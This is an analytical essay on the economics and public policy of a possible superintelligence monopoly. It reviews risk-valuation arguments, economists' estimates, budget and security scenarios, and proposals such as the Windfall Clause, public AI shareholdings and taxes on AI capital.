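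The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that extreme climate change can deserve a plan even if it is unlikely. Scientists have too little experience of very high greenhouse gas concentrations to rule out extreme warming. Weitzman showed that this uncertainty can produce a fat tail, in which the probability of more extreme outcomes falls only slowly, even if the underlying process would not produce one by itself. He also made the standard assumption that each further loss hurts more as people approach destitution, without any upper limit. In his model, the expected harm was then infinite, and society would give up almost everything to avoid the extreme outcomes.

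Weitzman did not recommend doing that. He took the result as a warning that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can depend on arbitrary choices about where to cut off the extremes. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the infinite result holds only under special conditions, since it requires both a sufficiently fat tail and unlimited harm.

We have even less experience with superintelligence than with extreme warming, so the case for a fat tail is at least as good. Naudé lists policy under fat-tailed catastrophic risk among the subjects economists of AI should study. The argument also holds when the harm is finite. In the worked example, people lose 30% of their consumption, and a policy can still be worth trillions of dollars. A finance ministry that plans only for its central forecast of AI may overlook most of its potential losses.

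### The value of keeping options open

The risk of a permanent loss also changes when a government should act. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible decision has a hidden drawback, because it prevents people from using what they learn later.

Suppose a government could hand most of its administration to one company's AI, but could never take it back. There is a 90% chance that this brings benefits worth 100 and a 10% chance that it causes losses of 600. The expected gain is 90 minus 60, or 30, so the plan passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if the government waits five years and learns whether the arrangement is safe, it can avoid the losses by going ahead only if it is. If the delay reduces the benefits to 80, the expected gain from waiting is 90% of 80, or 72.

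If the government could cancel the contract later and lose only 50, it should sign immediately, because the expected gain would be 85. The two versions have the same technology and the same odds, and differ only in whether the government can get out. This difference gives it a reason to pay for backup systems, trained staff and a second supplier, even if it expects never to use them.

Waiting is useful only if a government learns something from it and can still choose afterwards. Neither is certain with AI. A government that waits for proof can lose its options just as surely as one that acts rashly, because a rival country might go ahead in the meantime, a company might become too powerful to refuse, or the clearest evidence of danger might arrive too late to be useful.

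Policies against monopoly can also have irreversible effects. A ban on large AI projects could delay medical treatments until after some of the people who need them have died, and an agency with emergency powers over AI might be hard to abolish. This is a reason to prefer measures that a later government can repeal.

### What economists have calculated for AI catastrophe

Economists have estimated how much to spend on AI risk, but for catastrophes in general. The best-known estimate is by Charles Jones of Stanford University, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, in which the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many AI experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large. In most of the cases Jones considers, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce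 the risk, even if people care nothing about future generations.

The logic is similar to how governments value road safety. American agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth over $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones's figure is much lower because the spending might not work and each additional dollar achieves less than the one before.

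Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk of extinction a planner acting for everyone would accept in return for fast growth. In one comparison, consumption grows by 1.75% a year without an AI takeover and by 30% with one, and the planner discounts the future by 3% a year. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, the planner accepts up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction. If people are more averse to risk, so that welfare approaches a ceiling however rich they get, the planner accepts only about a 1 in 100,000 chance.

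The paper describes the more cautious version as realistic, but its result depends heavily on how rich people are at the start. Welfare in that version is 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum for survival. The paper's results imply that C is now about 47,000, so welfare is already close to its maximum of 1 and growth can add almost nothing. If C were 50, the same formula would allow a risk of about 1%, roughly a thousand times what it allows at 47,000.

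Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, even under the less cautious assumption, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This result applies to a world in which consumption grows by 30% a year, so dividing it by eight sets that world back by only about seven years. The figure is little guide to what a country with ordinary growth should spend now. It is also the value of removing the risk completely, which no budget can guarantee.

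Neither estimate transfers directly to a superintelligence monopoly. Jones studies a risk of death, whereas most people might survive a monopoly. Growiec and Prettner expect that a single AI would probably end up in charge after a takeover, and they count permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe. But they leave out people who deliberately misuse AI, so their model doesn't cover a company or government that controls an obedient ASI. These calculations show that economists can use standard methods to justify large spending on a small risk, but they don't establish how much to spend on this one.

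### Why GDP can hide the loss

A government that judged a superintelligence monopoly by its effect on GDP might not notice that anything had gone wrong. GDP measures how much a country produces, not who receives it, and the monopolist could produce a great deal.

Suppose a country has 100 people who each consume 100 units a year. One of them becomes a monopolist, and total output triples to 30,000 units. The monopolist now receives 23,070 units and the other 99 people receive 70 each. GDP has risen by 200%, but 99% of the people are 30% poorer. GDP per person has also tripled, so it doesn't show their loss either.

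A measure of welfare has to count people instead of dollars. One way is to calculate each person's welfare with the formula in which an extra dollar matters less to the rich, then take the average. By that measure, the change is as bad as if everyone had lost 26% of their consumption, because the monopolist's enormous gain adds little to the average compared with the losses of the other 99 people. A planner who looked only at the worst-off person would see a loss of 30%.

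Growiec and Prettner set out several of these alternatives. An AI that maximised the welfare a society gets from its total consumption would be indifferent to who consumed what. One that maximised the welfare of the worst-off would redistribute until everyone had the same. They conclude that even an AI designed to promote human welfare could leave large parts of the population badly off if it had the wrong formula. But their numerical results use one representative person, so they cannot distinguish shared abundance from a world in which one owner receives nearly everything.

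The 30% loss in the worked example should therefore be a loss to ordinary people, with each person counted equally. It could occur during a boom, and a policy that prevented it might even lower GDP. None of these measures includes the loss of recourse.

### Objections to planning for it

#### Pascal's mugging

Calculating expected loss can seem to justify anything if the imagined disaster is large enough. Naudé illustrates this with a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for a wallet containing $10 and promises to return in a few days with $1 million. If the victim thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance that he will keep his word, the expected return is $100, so handing over the wallet seems rational. If the victim thinks the chance is smaller, the mugger can promise a larger sum to make the exchange seem rational again.

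Naudé says a proper calculation should either cap how good or bad an outcome can be or ignore very small probabilities. He wants economists to study existential risk partly because he thinks longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future, will otherwise discredit the subject with its "Pascalian fanaticism."

The worked example already limits each person's loss to 30% of their consumption. If the chance of a monopoly were one in a billion instead of one in a hundred, the policy would be worth about $240,000 for the whole world, and no government would need to pursue it. A 1% chance is also not especially small. Towns build defences against hundred-year floods, which have a 1% chance of occurring in any year.

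One part of the objection remains. Nobody can show that the chance is 1% rather than 0.01%, and at 0.01% the policy would be worth a hundredth as much. This is a good reason to distrust any precise budget. It also favours cheap measures and measures that would be useful without a monopoly, since their value depends less on the exact probability.

#### Competing tail risks

The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that governments should not evaluate possible disasters one at a time. Even if preventing each disaster looks worthwhile on its own, preventing all of them may not be, because the total cost makes people poorer and each further sacrifice harder to bear. A government that spent 3% of a year's consumption on each of fifty disasters would spend one and a half times everything its people consume in a year. Money spent guarding against a superintelligence monopoly could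 instead go toward preventing pandemics, nuclear war or severe climate change, and pandemics, unlike such a monopoly, have happened before.

Experts in the Delphi study gave 18 of the 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and these risks cannot all be the top priority. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which risks would be cheapest to reduce, although a finance ministry most needs to know this. If spending $10 billion on a pandemic programme prevents $100 billion of expected loss, and spending the same on a monopoly programme prevents $30 billion, the pandemic programme should come first. The monopoly programme would still be worth funding if the government could afford both.

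Some policies reduce one tail risk and increase another. Releasing powerful models to everyone would make a monopoly less likely, but would also give terrorists access to them. Putting all advanced AI under one secure government project would do the reverse. A plan for dealing with a monopoly that ignored these effects could leave people less safe overall.

#### Who benefits from the talk

Critics of the AI industry object that talk of superintelligence serves the companies trying to build it. The prospect of a product powerful enough to take over the world may attract investors, and a government that expects one may offer its makers subsidies, cheap land and protection from foreign rivals. Focusing on a distant monopoly could also distract people from the market power that technology companies already have.

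This is a fair reason to discount what company executives say about their own technology. It does not show that they are wrong, since oil companies also have an interest in saying that the world needs oil. People outside the industry share the concern. Of the Delphi experts who gave their type of employer, 4% worked for frontier AI companies and 45% for universities. However, people who study AI risk professionally also benefit when others take it seriously.

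The objection that warnings about superintelligence are marketing is more useful for judging policies than for judging predictions. A company might warn about superintelligence and then ask for an exemption from antitrust law, or for safety rules that only the largest developers can afford to follow. Both would make a monopoly more likely. Stronger competition enforcement or a public claim on AI profits would cost the leading companies money, so support for these policies is harder to explain as marketing.

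## How far economists and governments have planned for it

In the past few years, economists have studied AI monopolies, collapsing wages and human extinction, and officials in at least one government have discussed a single controller of superintelligence. But hardly anyone has combined these subjects, and the most detailed budget scenarios still assume a state that can tax the winners. Several economists who write about superintelligence complain that their profession neglects it, which was largely true a few years ago but is less so now.

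### The older evidence of neglect

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) observed that modern macroeconomists had written "remarkably little" about the idea that AI could sharply accelerate economic growth. He warned that his account would probably seem like science fiction to readers trained in economics.

Nordhaus still took the idea seriously enough to test it. He reasoned that cheap computing speeds up the whole economy only if people and firms readily substitute information for other things. The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly buyers respond to relative prices. Suppose information makes up 10% of spending and its relative price halves ten times. If the elasticity is 2, information's share of spending rises to 99%, and the economy ends up growing about as fast as the information sector. If the elasticity is 0.5, the share falls to about 0.3%,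 and further progress in computing hardly affects growth. Nordhaus's tests on American data suggested that the singularity was not near. The tests predate today's language models, and they concern how fast the economy will grow, not who will control it.

The most thorough review is Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, which first circulated in 2020. It summarises 25 scenarios from the economic literature by their effects on growth and, where the models allow it, on wages and the labour share. It quotes the economist Richard Freeman's warning that workers who own no stake in the robots will become serfs, but its summary of the scenarios doesn't record how many owners there would be. Trammell and Korinek found that economists had paid little direct attention to explosive growth and that the risk of an AI catastrophe seemed to be absent from the literature.

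Naudé made much the same complaint in 2022, but he relied on both of these papers, so his paper adds little independent evidence. Anyone who writes about a subject also has a reason to call it neglected. Trammell and Korinek's finding deserves more weight because they reviewed the field's models one by one.

Economists can analyse radical scenarios when they choose to. In the revised version of their review, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower the labour share, while wages could rise or fall.

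### Sixteen chapters on transformative AI

In September 2025, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) held a conference on transformative AI at Stanford. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the organisers, told participants to suspend disbelief, assume that AI as capable as the world's best minds already existed, and work out what would follow in their own fields. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises the sixteen chapters that resulted.

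Several chapters cover part of the monopoly scenario. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton study AI providers with monopoly power. In their model, workers in countries that import AI can lose their jobs while the monopolist's high prices also reduce what they can buy, so AI can raise productivity and still make an importing country worse off. Pascual Restrepo models a long run in which the labour share approaches zero. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter explains how AI could favour central control, and the editors comment that who controls AI would then become "the central question of political economy". The volume also includes Charles Jones's estimates of how much to spend on AI safety, with a baseline of around 16% of GDP a year.

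Other chapters suggest the opposite. Chatterji, Rock and Talamás argue that large companies lose some of their traditional advantages once any startup can buy expert intelligence.

Judging by the editors' summaries, no chapter traces the whole path by which one controller could turn a lead in AI into political power. Athey and Scott Morton consider a monopolist that overcharges its customers, a much less serious problem than one that defies its government. In their chapter on public finance, Korinek and Lockwood consider taxing AI systems directly when wages no longer provide enough revenue, but that works only if the government can still collect the tax. The NBER doesn't allow its authors to make policy recommendations, so the volume could supply analysis for a plan but couldn't recommend one.

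Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) lists eight challenges for policymakers: income distribution, education, social and political stability, macroeconomic policy, antitrust, intellectual property, the environment and global AI governance. A superintelligence monopoly would involve at least half of them. The NBER editors' research agenda has nine "grand challenges", including decision-making power and AI safety. Economists could use both lists to choose research topics, but a finance ministry couldn't use either to estimate its revenue under a monopoly.

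### The budget scenarios

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) provides figures that a finance ministry could use. It starts from the projections of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress. The CBO assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) over the next decade, and has published no figure for later years. The paper adds four scenarios for the next thirty years, each with a larger effect.

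| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Reduction in workers | Who gets the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains for everyone | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to their income |
| More inequality | 0.5 points | None | Workers and capital owners in the top fifth |
| Job losses, with new jobs emerging | 0.5 points | 2% | Workers and capital owners in the top fifth |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the top fifth |

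Even the mildest scenario depends heavily on politics. After thirty years, GDP is 16% higher and federal debt is 39 percentage points of GDP lower than the 175% the CBO projects. About 30 of those 39 points come from the assumption that public spending will not keep pace with the economy. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would allow spending to lag, since it has kept many kinds of spending roughly stable as a share of GDP for decades.

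In the most extreme scenario, an extra percentage point of growth a year makes the economy about 35% larger after thirty years. At the explosive rate of 30% a year, the economy would grow by 35% in about fourteen months. The extra income goes to capital owners in the top fifth of the population, who number in the millions. None of the four scenarios includes a single dominant controller or a company that the government cannot tax.

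Dynan and colleagues also name three possibilities they do not explore: AI might have little effect, it might help lower earners most, or people might use their higher earnings to work less. They think the first would raise no significant new issues for fiscal policy, and the other two would probably create less public demand for policy changes. None of the three is a more extreme harm than the scenarios in the table. For the scenarios they did explore, they picked effects that had recently attracted attention from scholars and the public. This is a sensible way to choose scenarios for policymakers, but it tends to leave out possibilities that few people are already discussing.

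### A government workshop on a single superintelligence

Canadian officials have considered more extreme outcomes. In March 2025, the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About thirty people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes what the group considered.

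They combined five possible paths for AI capabilities, two levels of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers, which gave thirty combinations. From these they selected five scenarios set in 2030, with a preference for extreme ones because planners usually neglect them:

- In "AI Stall", progress nearly stops and many companies sell cheap, reliable AI.
- In "Precarious Precipice", AI does much office work but remains short of human level in some abilities.
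- In "Hypercompetition", two or more companies or governments each control an ASI.
- In "Hyperpower", one company or government controls the only ASI.
- In "Rogue ASI", nobody controls it.

The "Hyperpower" scenario is effectively a superintelligence monopoly. The leader uses its AI to build better AI, then uses the resulting artificial superintelligence (ASI) to hold back competitors. This could lead to "global tyranny", perhaps permanently. In different versions, the controller is the American government, an American company, the Chinese government, a Chinese company, or a group of governments sharing control through an international organisation. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that whoever controls the first ASI would probably end up controlling both the government and the AI companies, so the distinction between a corporate and a state monopoly might not last.

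They doubt that people could control an ASI at all by 2030. They still included "Hyperpower" because some companies and policymakers are aiming for a controllable ASI, so its dangers matter even if the aim is unrealistic.

The economics of the scenario takes up only a few lines, which describe a large productivity gap between the controller and everyone else, rapid growth, new industries, and a chance to redistribute the wealth. Cass-Beggs and da Mota give no figures for wages, prices or tax revenue. Dynan and colleagues do give figures, but not for a scenario with a controller. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also note that their conclusions don't necessarily reflect the views of the participants or their organisations, so the Ottawa workshop is evidence that Canadian officials have thought about a monopoly, but not that Canada has a policy on it.

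### The economists' letter

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers published an open letter. They included 16 Nobel laureates, and the organisers were Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham of METR (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Two days later the letter had nearly 2,000 signatures (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026). The signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that they also included the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, and read the letter as an admission that the profession is "flying blind".

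The four-sentence letter says that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It says the change could bring risks, "including large-scale job displacement", and opportunities such as much higher living standards. It ends by urging economists, policymakers and the heads of technology companies to start studying these economic effects immediately, and to create "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people and benefiting society.

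The signatories name only one risk, job displacement, and propose no particular policy. Some of them went further in separate statements. Agrawal warned that AI might severely concentrate wealth, depending on how societies redesign their political and economic systems. Yoshua Bengio said people should make "collective, democratic choices" about AI instead of letting market forces leave most citizens behind, according to the Associated Press (2026).

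Axios says the letter drew broad support because its text is vague. Economists who disagree about taxes, antitrust and the likely pace of AI could all sign it, but probably far fewer would have signed a letter about a superintelligence monopoly. The letter is therefore good evidence that prominent economists now take radical AI seriously, but it is little help in judging how they rank the dangers.

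Some economists, including Basu, Carvalho, Myerson and Thompson, have addressed the concentration of power much more directly. Their work weakens the claim that economists ignore the subject. But it consists of essays and theoretical papers, which a treasury would still have to turn into scenarios for its own country.

### Why planners leave it out

#### The models

Trammell and Korinek offer the best-documented explanation for the older neglect. Output per person in industrialised countries has grown by a steady 2% to 3% a year since roughly the Industrial Revolution. Growth economists normally want their models to reproduce this, so they choose assumptions that rule out explosive growth. In a 2019 paper, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones took an AI-driven growth explosion more seriously than most, but they still treated the case in which research continues to need people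 as the "natural" one, partly because growth would otherwise explode too easily.

Another reason economists have left out catastrophe is that, as Trammell and Korinek point out, existing growth models contain no obvious mechanism by which more productive machines could endanger anyone. In a typical model, firms compete, owners keep what they own, and more machines mean more output. Nobody in the model can use the machines to seize a rival's factory or ignore a tax bill.

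Economists also have models of monopoly, theft and dictatorship, including Olson's. But these belong to other branches of economics, and analysing a superintelligence monopoly requires combining them with a model of growth. Trammell and Korinek suggest one connection, which is that people can strike as long as production needs their work, so an ordinary prediction about the labour share is also a prediction about power.

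#### The lack of data

Dynan and colleagues could adapt an existing CBO analysis to estimate the effect of faster productivity growth. Nobody has similar estimates for a superintelligence monopoly, because nothing like it has happened. Even for their much milder scenarios, Dynan and colleagues found it "exceedingly difficult" to assign probabilities. But missing data cannot be the whole explanation, since economists have studied climate catastrophes that nobody has experienced, and the NBER researchers analysed a technology whose existence they had to assume.

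#### Earlier false alarms

People have worried for more than two centuries that machines would replace them, as Nordhaus recounts. In 1930, Keynes imagined a future so prosperous that people would struggle to fill their leisure. In 1965, Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and economics, expected computers to be able to do anything a man can do "in our time". The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2012, yet Nordhaus found no recent acceleration in productivity. In 2015, therefore, economists who had ignored these warnings still seemed to be right.

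This record is a good reason to doubt predictions of imminent mass unemployment. It is less useful for judging the risk of a monopoly, because the old warnings were mostly about jobs and leisure. Simon expected almost all the gains from automation to go to workers. Nordhaus thinks Simon reached that conclusion by wrongly assuming that capital's share of income would stay about the same. Past warnings also came when machines still required human labor, while the question here is what happens if they no longer do.

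#### Political horizons and divided responsibility

The Ottawa scenarios were set only five years ahead, about one parliamentary term, so a minister who believed that an ASI could arrive by then would have an immediate personal interest in preparing. If ministers do nothing, the more likely reason is that they don't believe it or have never heard the case. The usual explanation, that politicians have little to gain from preventing a disaster voters will never see and much to lose by spending money on it, fits climate change better than AI.

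Divided responsibility is a more convincing obstacle. Dynan and colleagues write about budgets and expressly leave out regulation and national security. The Ottawa workshop dealt with national security and barely touched on budgets. Ministries divide the work in a similar way. If a leading AI company wanted to buy a chip maker, the competition authority would ask whether prices would rise, the finance ministry whether tax revenue would fall, and the security ministry whether the country would stay ahead of its rivals. All three could approve the purchase for good reasons without anyone asking whether the company was becoming too powerful to regulate. The two documents only illustrate this problem, however, and don't show how much it contributes to the neglect.

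### The case for starting with likelier problems

Planners can reasonably reply that they have prioritized more immediate problems. In the NBER volume, Manning and Aguirre estimate that 7.2 million American workers are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. Governments can identify and help these workers, who may need support whether AI has one supplier or ten, and it would be wrong to neglect them to prepare for a global dictatorship.

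John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, objected more strongly to the economists' letter, arguing that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He said it was lucky that nobody steered the development of the steam engine, and that the people who steered nuclear power destroyed it. Daron Acemoglu, who signed the letter, wrote that steering AI "must be a first priority". He described the current focus on artificial general intelligence as, in effect, an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work.

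Cochrane's warning applies mainly to intervention. A government can analyse a scenario without regulating anything, and doing so makes it less likely to regulate in ignorance later. Even allowing for the case for planning for unlikely disasters, the argument from likelihood supports giving most of the money and staff to job loss, but it does not support leaving the monopoly out altogether. Analysis can be done on a small scale; the Ottawa workshop occupied about thirty people for a day.

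Plans for job loss also depend on who ends up with power. A government that expects to support displaced workers by taxing AI profits needs to know how many companies will earn those profits and whether it could still make them pay. In the "capital wins" scenario, millions of owners live under American law and the Treasury can tax each of them. A fifth scenario could keep the same growth and job losses but give all the extra income to one company. Economists could easily calculate the revenue at today's tax rates, then ask how much of it the company would be willing to pay.

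## Giving the public a claim on AI profits in advance

A company that dominated the economy could pay everyone else a comfortable income and still be very rich. Several proposals would commit AI companies or their owners to sharing the gains through a contract, a public shareholding or a tax. All of them need someone who can enforce payment, so they have to be in place before a company becomes too powerful for courts and tax authorities to control.

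### Why the promise has to come early

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the person who made it will want to break it when the time comes to carry it out. Suppose a company promises to give away $20 of every $100 it earns from superintelligence. While courts can enforce the promise, breaking it might cost the company $50 in damages and seized assets, so it gives away the $20. If the company can later ignore the courts, breaking the promise costs it nothing and saves it $20, so it has a reason to do so even if it was sincere at the start.

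A government that wants companies to build data centres will promise not to confiscate them, but once they are built, it can confiscate them without losing that investment. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, find that an unexpected one-off tax on existing capital does less economic damage than taxing investment returns every year. They still consider such a tax impractical because investors would fear expropriation.

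Sharing is also easier to agree on before anyone knows who will win. The philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Suppose five companies each have a one in five chance of winning 100, and the losers get nothing. If they agree to split half of the winnings equally among all five, the winner ends up with 60 and each loser gets 10. Each company still expects 20 on average, but with much less risk, so a cautious owner should sign. A company that already knows it has won would lose 40 by signing.

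The veil of ignorance is already thin for AI, because companies and countries have some idea of who is likely to win. A company with an 80% chance of winning a prize of 100 would expect 80 without the agreement and only 50 with it. Most leading developers are American, and most countries know they don't have one. Governments also tend to act late. *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025) describes the income tax and the welfare state as responses to major economic shifts that "sometimes" came "belatedly". Late action still worked in those cases because the state could tax factory owners even after a delay.

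### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes the best-developed contract. An AI company would voluntarily sign a binding agreement to donate part of its profits if those profits ever became a noticeable share of world output. It would sign with a "distributor", a body that would spend the money for the benefit of people everywhere and could sue if the company did not pay.

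The illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets. The company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above 10%. If its profits are 5% of world output, it owes 0.009% of world output for the second bracket (1% of 0.9 points) and 0.8% for the third (20% of 4 points). The total is 0.809% of world output, or about 16% of its profits. The dollar figures in the table assume world output of $112 trillion, roughly the present level.

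| Profit as a share of world output | Payment as a share of world output | Payment | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.009% | $10 billion | 0.9% |
| 2% | 0.209% | $234 billion | 10% |
| 5% | 0.809% | $906 billion | 16% |
| 10% | 1.809% | $2.0 trillion | 18% |
| 30% | 11.809% | $13.2 trillion | 39% |

The payment from the 5% company comes to about $110 a year for each person in the world. That would matter a great deal to the poorest people, but nobody could live on it in a rich country. The company would keep 84% of its profits, before tax, and most of its power.

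Companies might sign because the promise costs little while a windfall is unlikely. In *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter paper on the same idea, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. It would then owe about $488 billion a year. They estimate that the expected cost, discounted to 2019, is less than $1 billion, comparable to the cash donations of the largest corporate donor in 2015. In return, the company might recruit staff more easily and face less hostility from governments.

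The low expected cost of promising a share of future AI profits is also the main legal argument for doing so. American company directors have to act in the company's interest, and courts give them wide latitude over donations that look reasonable at the time. But if the company had a 10% chance of owing the promised money starting in ten years, the expected cost would be about $190 billion, which directors would find much harder to defend to shareholders. Companies can therefore sign such a contract most easily when hardly anyone expects it to require a payment.

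A company that had signed could try to reduce its reported profits. O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of the whole corporate group, including affiliates, so moving income to a subsidiary abroad would not help. Spending is harder to police. If the company in the example spent an extra $4.6 trillion on research, its profit would fall from $5.6 trillion to $1 trillion and its payment from $906 billion to about $9 billion, while its lead in AI might grow. Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust, a group that works on sharing AI wealth, writes in *The Missing Institution* that "profits are pliable" and that companies can put off reaching a threshold indefinitely.

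### Shares instead of promises

A public shareholding gives people part of the company, so they benefit from its growth even in years when it reports little profit. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) sets out policy ideas for the move towards superintelligence. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, these include a Public Wealth Fund that would cover every citizen, even those with no money in financial markets. As The Decoder summarises it, the fund would pass the proceeds of AI growth directly to citizens. OpenAI also suggests higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings.

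OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5% stake in the company, according to a report that Abdullahi relayed in July 2026 in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. The stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or a little over $180 per American, at the valuation reported in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

Hill and Menke's newspaper column *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* describes a larger version from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in which six big companies each give up 5%. They value the combined stake at about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year while prices rose by 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years, an average of roughly $400 per American per year, but the fund would then be empty. Hill and Menke prefer a permanent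 fund like Norway's, whose investment returns now contribute more to the state budget than oil does.

Senator Bernie Sanders's planned American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would go much further, taking half the stock of the leading AI companies through a one-time tax payable in shares. According to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*, the government would hold voting shares and have equal representation on each board.

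Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, collects objections from senators of both parties. Mike Rounds worries that the government would tie itself to one company and miss a better one. Angus King sees a conflict of interest when the government regulates a company it partly owns. This conflict grows with the stake. If a safety rule lowered a company's value by $100 billion, the public fund would lose $5 billion with a 5% stake and $50 billion with a 50% stake. A government that relied on the fund to pay pensions might hesitate to pass the rule, or to break up the company.

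Shares can also lose value just when people need the money. American state and local pension funds held between $578 billion and $707 billion of AI-related shares in June 2026, according to UA.News' *Пенсійні фонди мають до $706,6 млрд в акціях ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of a report in *Fortune*. Nvidia, their largest AI holding, fell by 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November before partly recovering. Such a fall is a serious problem for a pension fund, but it matters less for a fund meant as insurance against one company taking over the economy, because the winner's shares would then be worth a great deal. The insurance fund would need to own shares in every plausible winner, including foreign ones.

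### Taxes when few people earn wages

Korinek and Lockwood ask what governments should tax as AI takes over more work. (They disclose that Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and say the company had no input.) They divide the transition into two stages.

In the first stage, people earn little from work but still consume most of what the machines produce. Consumption taxes therefore replace wage taxes as the main source of revenue, and the government distributes the revenue equally among everyone. A steady 25% tax on consumption has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth. Someone who sells $1 million of AI shares and spends the proceeds gets $800,000 worth of goods. Taxes on chatbot subscriptions or robot cleaners fit this stage, provided that only final consumers pay them, because taxing the chips and robots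 that businesses use would discourage investment.

A consumption tax raises little money from an owner who hardly consumes. If the company with $5.6 trillion of profits reinvested nearly everything, and its owners spent only $100 billion on themselves, a 25% tax would collect $20 billion of that. This resembles Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, in which AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes that never reach human consumers. The government then has to tax the AI capital itself, and Korinek and Lockwood compare choosing the tax rate to harvesting a growing stock. In a simple version of their model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%.

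The rate is so low because whatever people leave in place keeps growing. Suppose AI capital is worth $100 trillion and grows by 30% a year before tax. A 4% harvest brings in $4 trillion in the first year, and a 20% harvest brings in $20 trillion. But the capital grows by 26% a year under the lower rate and only 10% under the higher one, so after about twelve years the lower rate brings in more each year.

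People gain from this patience only if the AI's owner is still paying in twelve years, so the public should take more now if its claim is less secure. If there were a 10% chance each year that the payments would stop for good, then by the same reasoning that risk would be added to the discount rate, raising the best tax rate to about 14%.

A monopolist's extra profit is a good thing to tax in both stages. Economists use the term "rent" for profit beyond what investors needed to make an investment worthwhile, and taxing rent does not discourage investment. If investors needed $10 billion a year and the company earns $60 billion, the other $50 billion looks like rent. But if they had only a one in six chance of success at the start, $60 billion was just enough to make investing worthwhile, and none of it is rent. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that the two cases are hard to tell apart. They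 therefore see public shareholdings and windfall clauses as useful preparation, since these cost companies little if AI disappoints.

Basu's proposal has a different purpose, which is mainly to limit the power of a few people who control AI systems. In Mint, an Indian newspaper, he calls for a special tax on the wealth of the super-rich, with the proceeds going to people below a certain income. He doesn't propose a rate, but it would have to be high to reduce their power. A fortune that grows by 30% a year doubles in 2.6 years, and with a 5% annual wealth tax it still doubles in 3.3 years. The tax would have to take about 23% a year just to stop it growing. Governments have little experience of enforcing such rates, and the owners would have a strong incentive to move abroad.

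### People in countries without an AI company

Most people live in countries that couldn't tax a dominant AI company's profits even if it obeyed every law. Suppose a Kenyan subsidiary sells $100 million of AI services and pays $95 million to a sister company in a low-tax country for the right to use the model. Kenya can then tax only $5 million of profit.

A tax on sales is harder to avoid because customers can't move so easily. It can also make a foreign monopolist pay part of the bill. For example, suppose customers would buy 100 units of a service if it were free, and one unit fewer for each dollar added to the price. A monopolist with no costs would charge $50. With a tax of $20 per unit, its most profitable price is $60 including the tax, so it absorbs half the tax. The government collects $800, while customers lose $450 through higher prices and forgone purchases. The country comes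 out ahead unless the company responds by withdrawing its service.

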